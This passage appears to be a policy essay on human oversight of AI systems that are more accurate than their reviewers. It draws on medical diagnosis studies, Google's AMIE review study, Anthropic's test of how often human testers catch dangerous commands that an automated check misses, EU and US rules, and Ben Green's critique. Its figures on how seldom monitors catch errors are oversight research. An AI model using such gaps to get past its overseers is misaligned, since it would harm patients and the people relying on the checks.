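In April 2026, *Science* published a study by Brodeur and colleagues that compared an OpenAI language model with physicians on written cases and on real patients in a Boston emergency department. Using the same triage records, which contained little information, the model gave the right diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases, while two experienced physicians did so in about half. The study included fewer than 80 emergency patients, and a physician at the bedside would have seen and heard things that were not in the record. Nobody in this comparison was overseeing the AI, but if results like these hold up, many reviewers will soon be checking systems that are right more often than they are. The dermatologists were already in this position, with 65% accuracy compared with their AI's 79%.

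A weaker reviewer can still be useful if she notices the particular cases in which the AI is wrong. But the better the AI is, the harder this becomes. Suppose that a reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors and also overrides 5% of its right answers, replacing them with wrong ones. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy with the reviewer |
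|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 300 | 475 | 93.3% |
| 99% | 60 | 495 | 94.7% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in each row, but she raises the accuracy of the first system and lowers the accuracy of the other two. With the most accurate system, she would have to override fewer than 0.6% of correct answers to avoid lowering accuracy.

Whether a reviewer is worth having also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the 60 errors are fatal doses and a mistaken override leads only to an unnecessary blood test, the reviewer is worth having. In the last row, oversight does more good than harm if an uncorrected error is more than about eight times as bad as a mistaken override. This suggests giving weaker reviewers milder options, such as delaying the decision, asking for a test or calling a colleague. Utah's physicians did something similar when they asked for more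 information instead of refusing a renewal.

Google's research on its medical system AMIE shows how physicians oversee a strong AI. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a version of AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios without giving them medical advice, then wrote a note with possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians did the same task under the same restrictions. Experienced primary care physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, edited them, and decided whether to send the message.

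They sent AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent physicians who knew the correct answers then compared the diagnoses before and after editing. The edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four scenarios and made them worse in 13. By contrast, edits improved the diagnoses of the early-career physicians in 12 scenarios, and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten.

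On average, the reviewers indicated that 40% of the sections needed edits likely to be clinically relevant, and they reported a better experience overseeing AMIE than overseeing the early-career physicians. But the independent physicians approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

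These results don't show that physicians should stop reviewing AMIE's work. Some edits served purposes that a diagnosis score doesn't measure, such as sending a patient for urgent care or removing invented details, and editing did less harm to treatment plans. The clinicians were also unfamiliar with the restrictions, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates how well they can perform. After review, the leading diagnosis in AMIE's notes was right in 81.7% of scenarios, so only about a dozen can have been wrong, too few to estimate how often reviewers catch a mistake. Review also took about 60% as long as a full text consultation, and a health system paying for that time would want better evidence that review prevents harm.

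Anthropic's test also suggests that adding a weak reviewer to a stronger check may help little. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of those the automated check missed. As the programmer Willison points out, the automated check still misses 11%. One would hope that a person could help with those commands, but these testers hardly did. An organization that plans to put a human reviewer behind an automated one should therefore test that person on the errors the automation misses.

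Ground truth becomes scarce when the AI is better than the expert panel that would otherwise supply it. Sometimes the right answer emerges later, as when a patient's illness becomes obvious a week after triage, but nobody learns which treatment would have worked best for a patient who received a different one. Seeded errors avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows they are errors. But people can plant only errors that they can think of or have already found, and a system that surpasses its reviewers may make subtler ones. A good score on seeded errors would therefore show that reviewers can catch known kinds of mistakes, but not whether they can catch unfamiliar ones.

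### What the rules ask for

The most explicit requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

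Article 14 focuses on what overseers can do. A reviewer can have a stop button, proper training and a warning about automation bias, and still miss most errors. The medical students in the prescribing simulation knew that the alerts could be wrong and made the mistakes anyway. But the article also uses the word "effectively", which regulators could reasonably read as requiring evidence that overseers catch mistakes. The postponement gives regulators time to say what evidence they would accept.

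A US federal rule finalized in December 2023 requires certified health record software to let users give feedback on certain kinds of decision support. The software must also let the hospital export that feedback with the advice given, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This is nearly everything a hospital needs to calculate an override rate, but it does not include whether the advice was right. The feedback requirement covers support based on established rules and guidelines, but not support based on predictive models. The government has since proposed to cut back its certification requirements.

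The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different test. Under federal law, some decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, concerns what the software is for and what it shows the clinician. A developer can meet the review condition by displaying the software's sources and reasoning, without measuring how often clinicians look at them or reject a bad recommendation.

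Utah's pilots fall partly outside these arrangements. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. In practice, the contract between the state and the company sets the standard for oversight.

### Should the law require human oversight?

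Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known criticism of such requirements. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. By assuming that people can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

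The evidence since then mostly supports the first objection, though not in its strongest form. Physicians did improve other clinicians' notes in the AMIE study, and Utah's physicians held up about one in eleven recommended renewals. Reviewers seem to do worst when errors are rare and requests are many, or when the system is better than they are. Unfortunately, people will use more capable AI under roughly these conditions.

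There is still a good case for keeping the requirements. Even a reviewer who catches one dangerous action in seven prevents some harm, provided her mistaken overrides do little harm themselves. Somebody has to be able to stop a system that starts to fail in a way its developers did not foresee. And if the law dropped the requirements, a company could remove its reviewers without having to show that it had replaced them with something better.

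The second objection is harder to answer, because a requirement for oversight that nobody tests can make a system look safer than it is. Green's demand for evidence would help, and regulators could adopt it without abolishing oversight. Utah, for example, could make each reduction in physician review depend on how many known errors the physicians and the software catch, as well as how often they agree. If physicians missed most of the errors, the state would have no reason to count their review as a safeguard in the first phase. It would then need to restrict the software to drugs where a mistake does little harm until it had a better safeguard.
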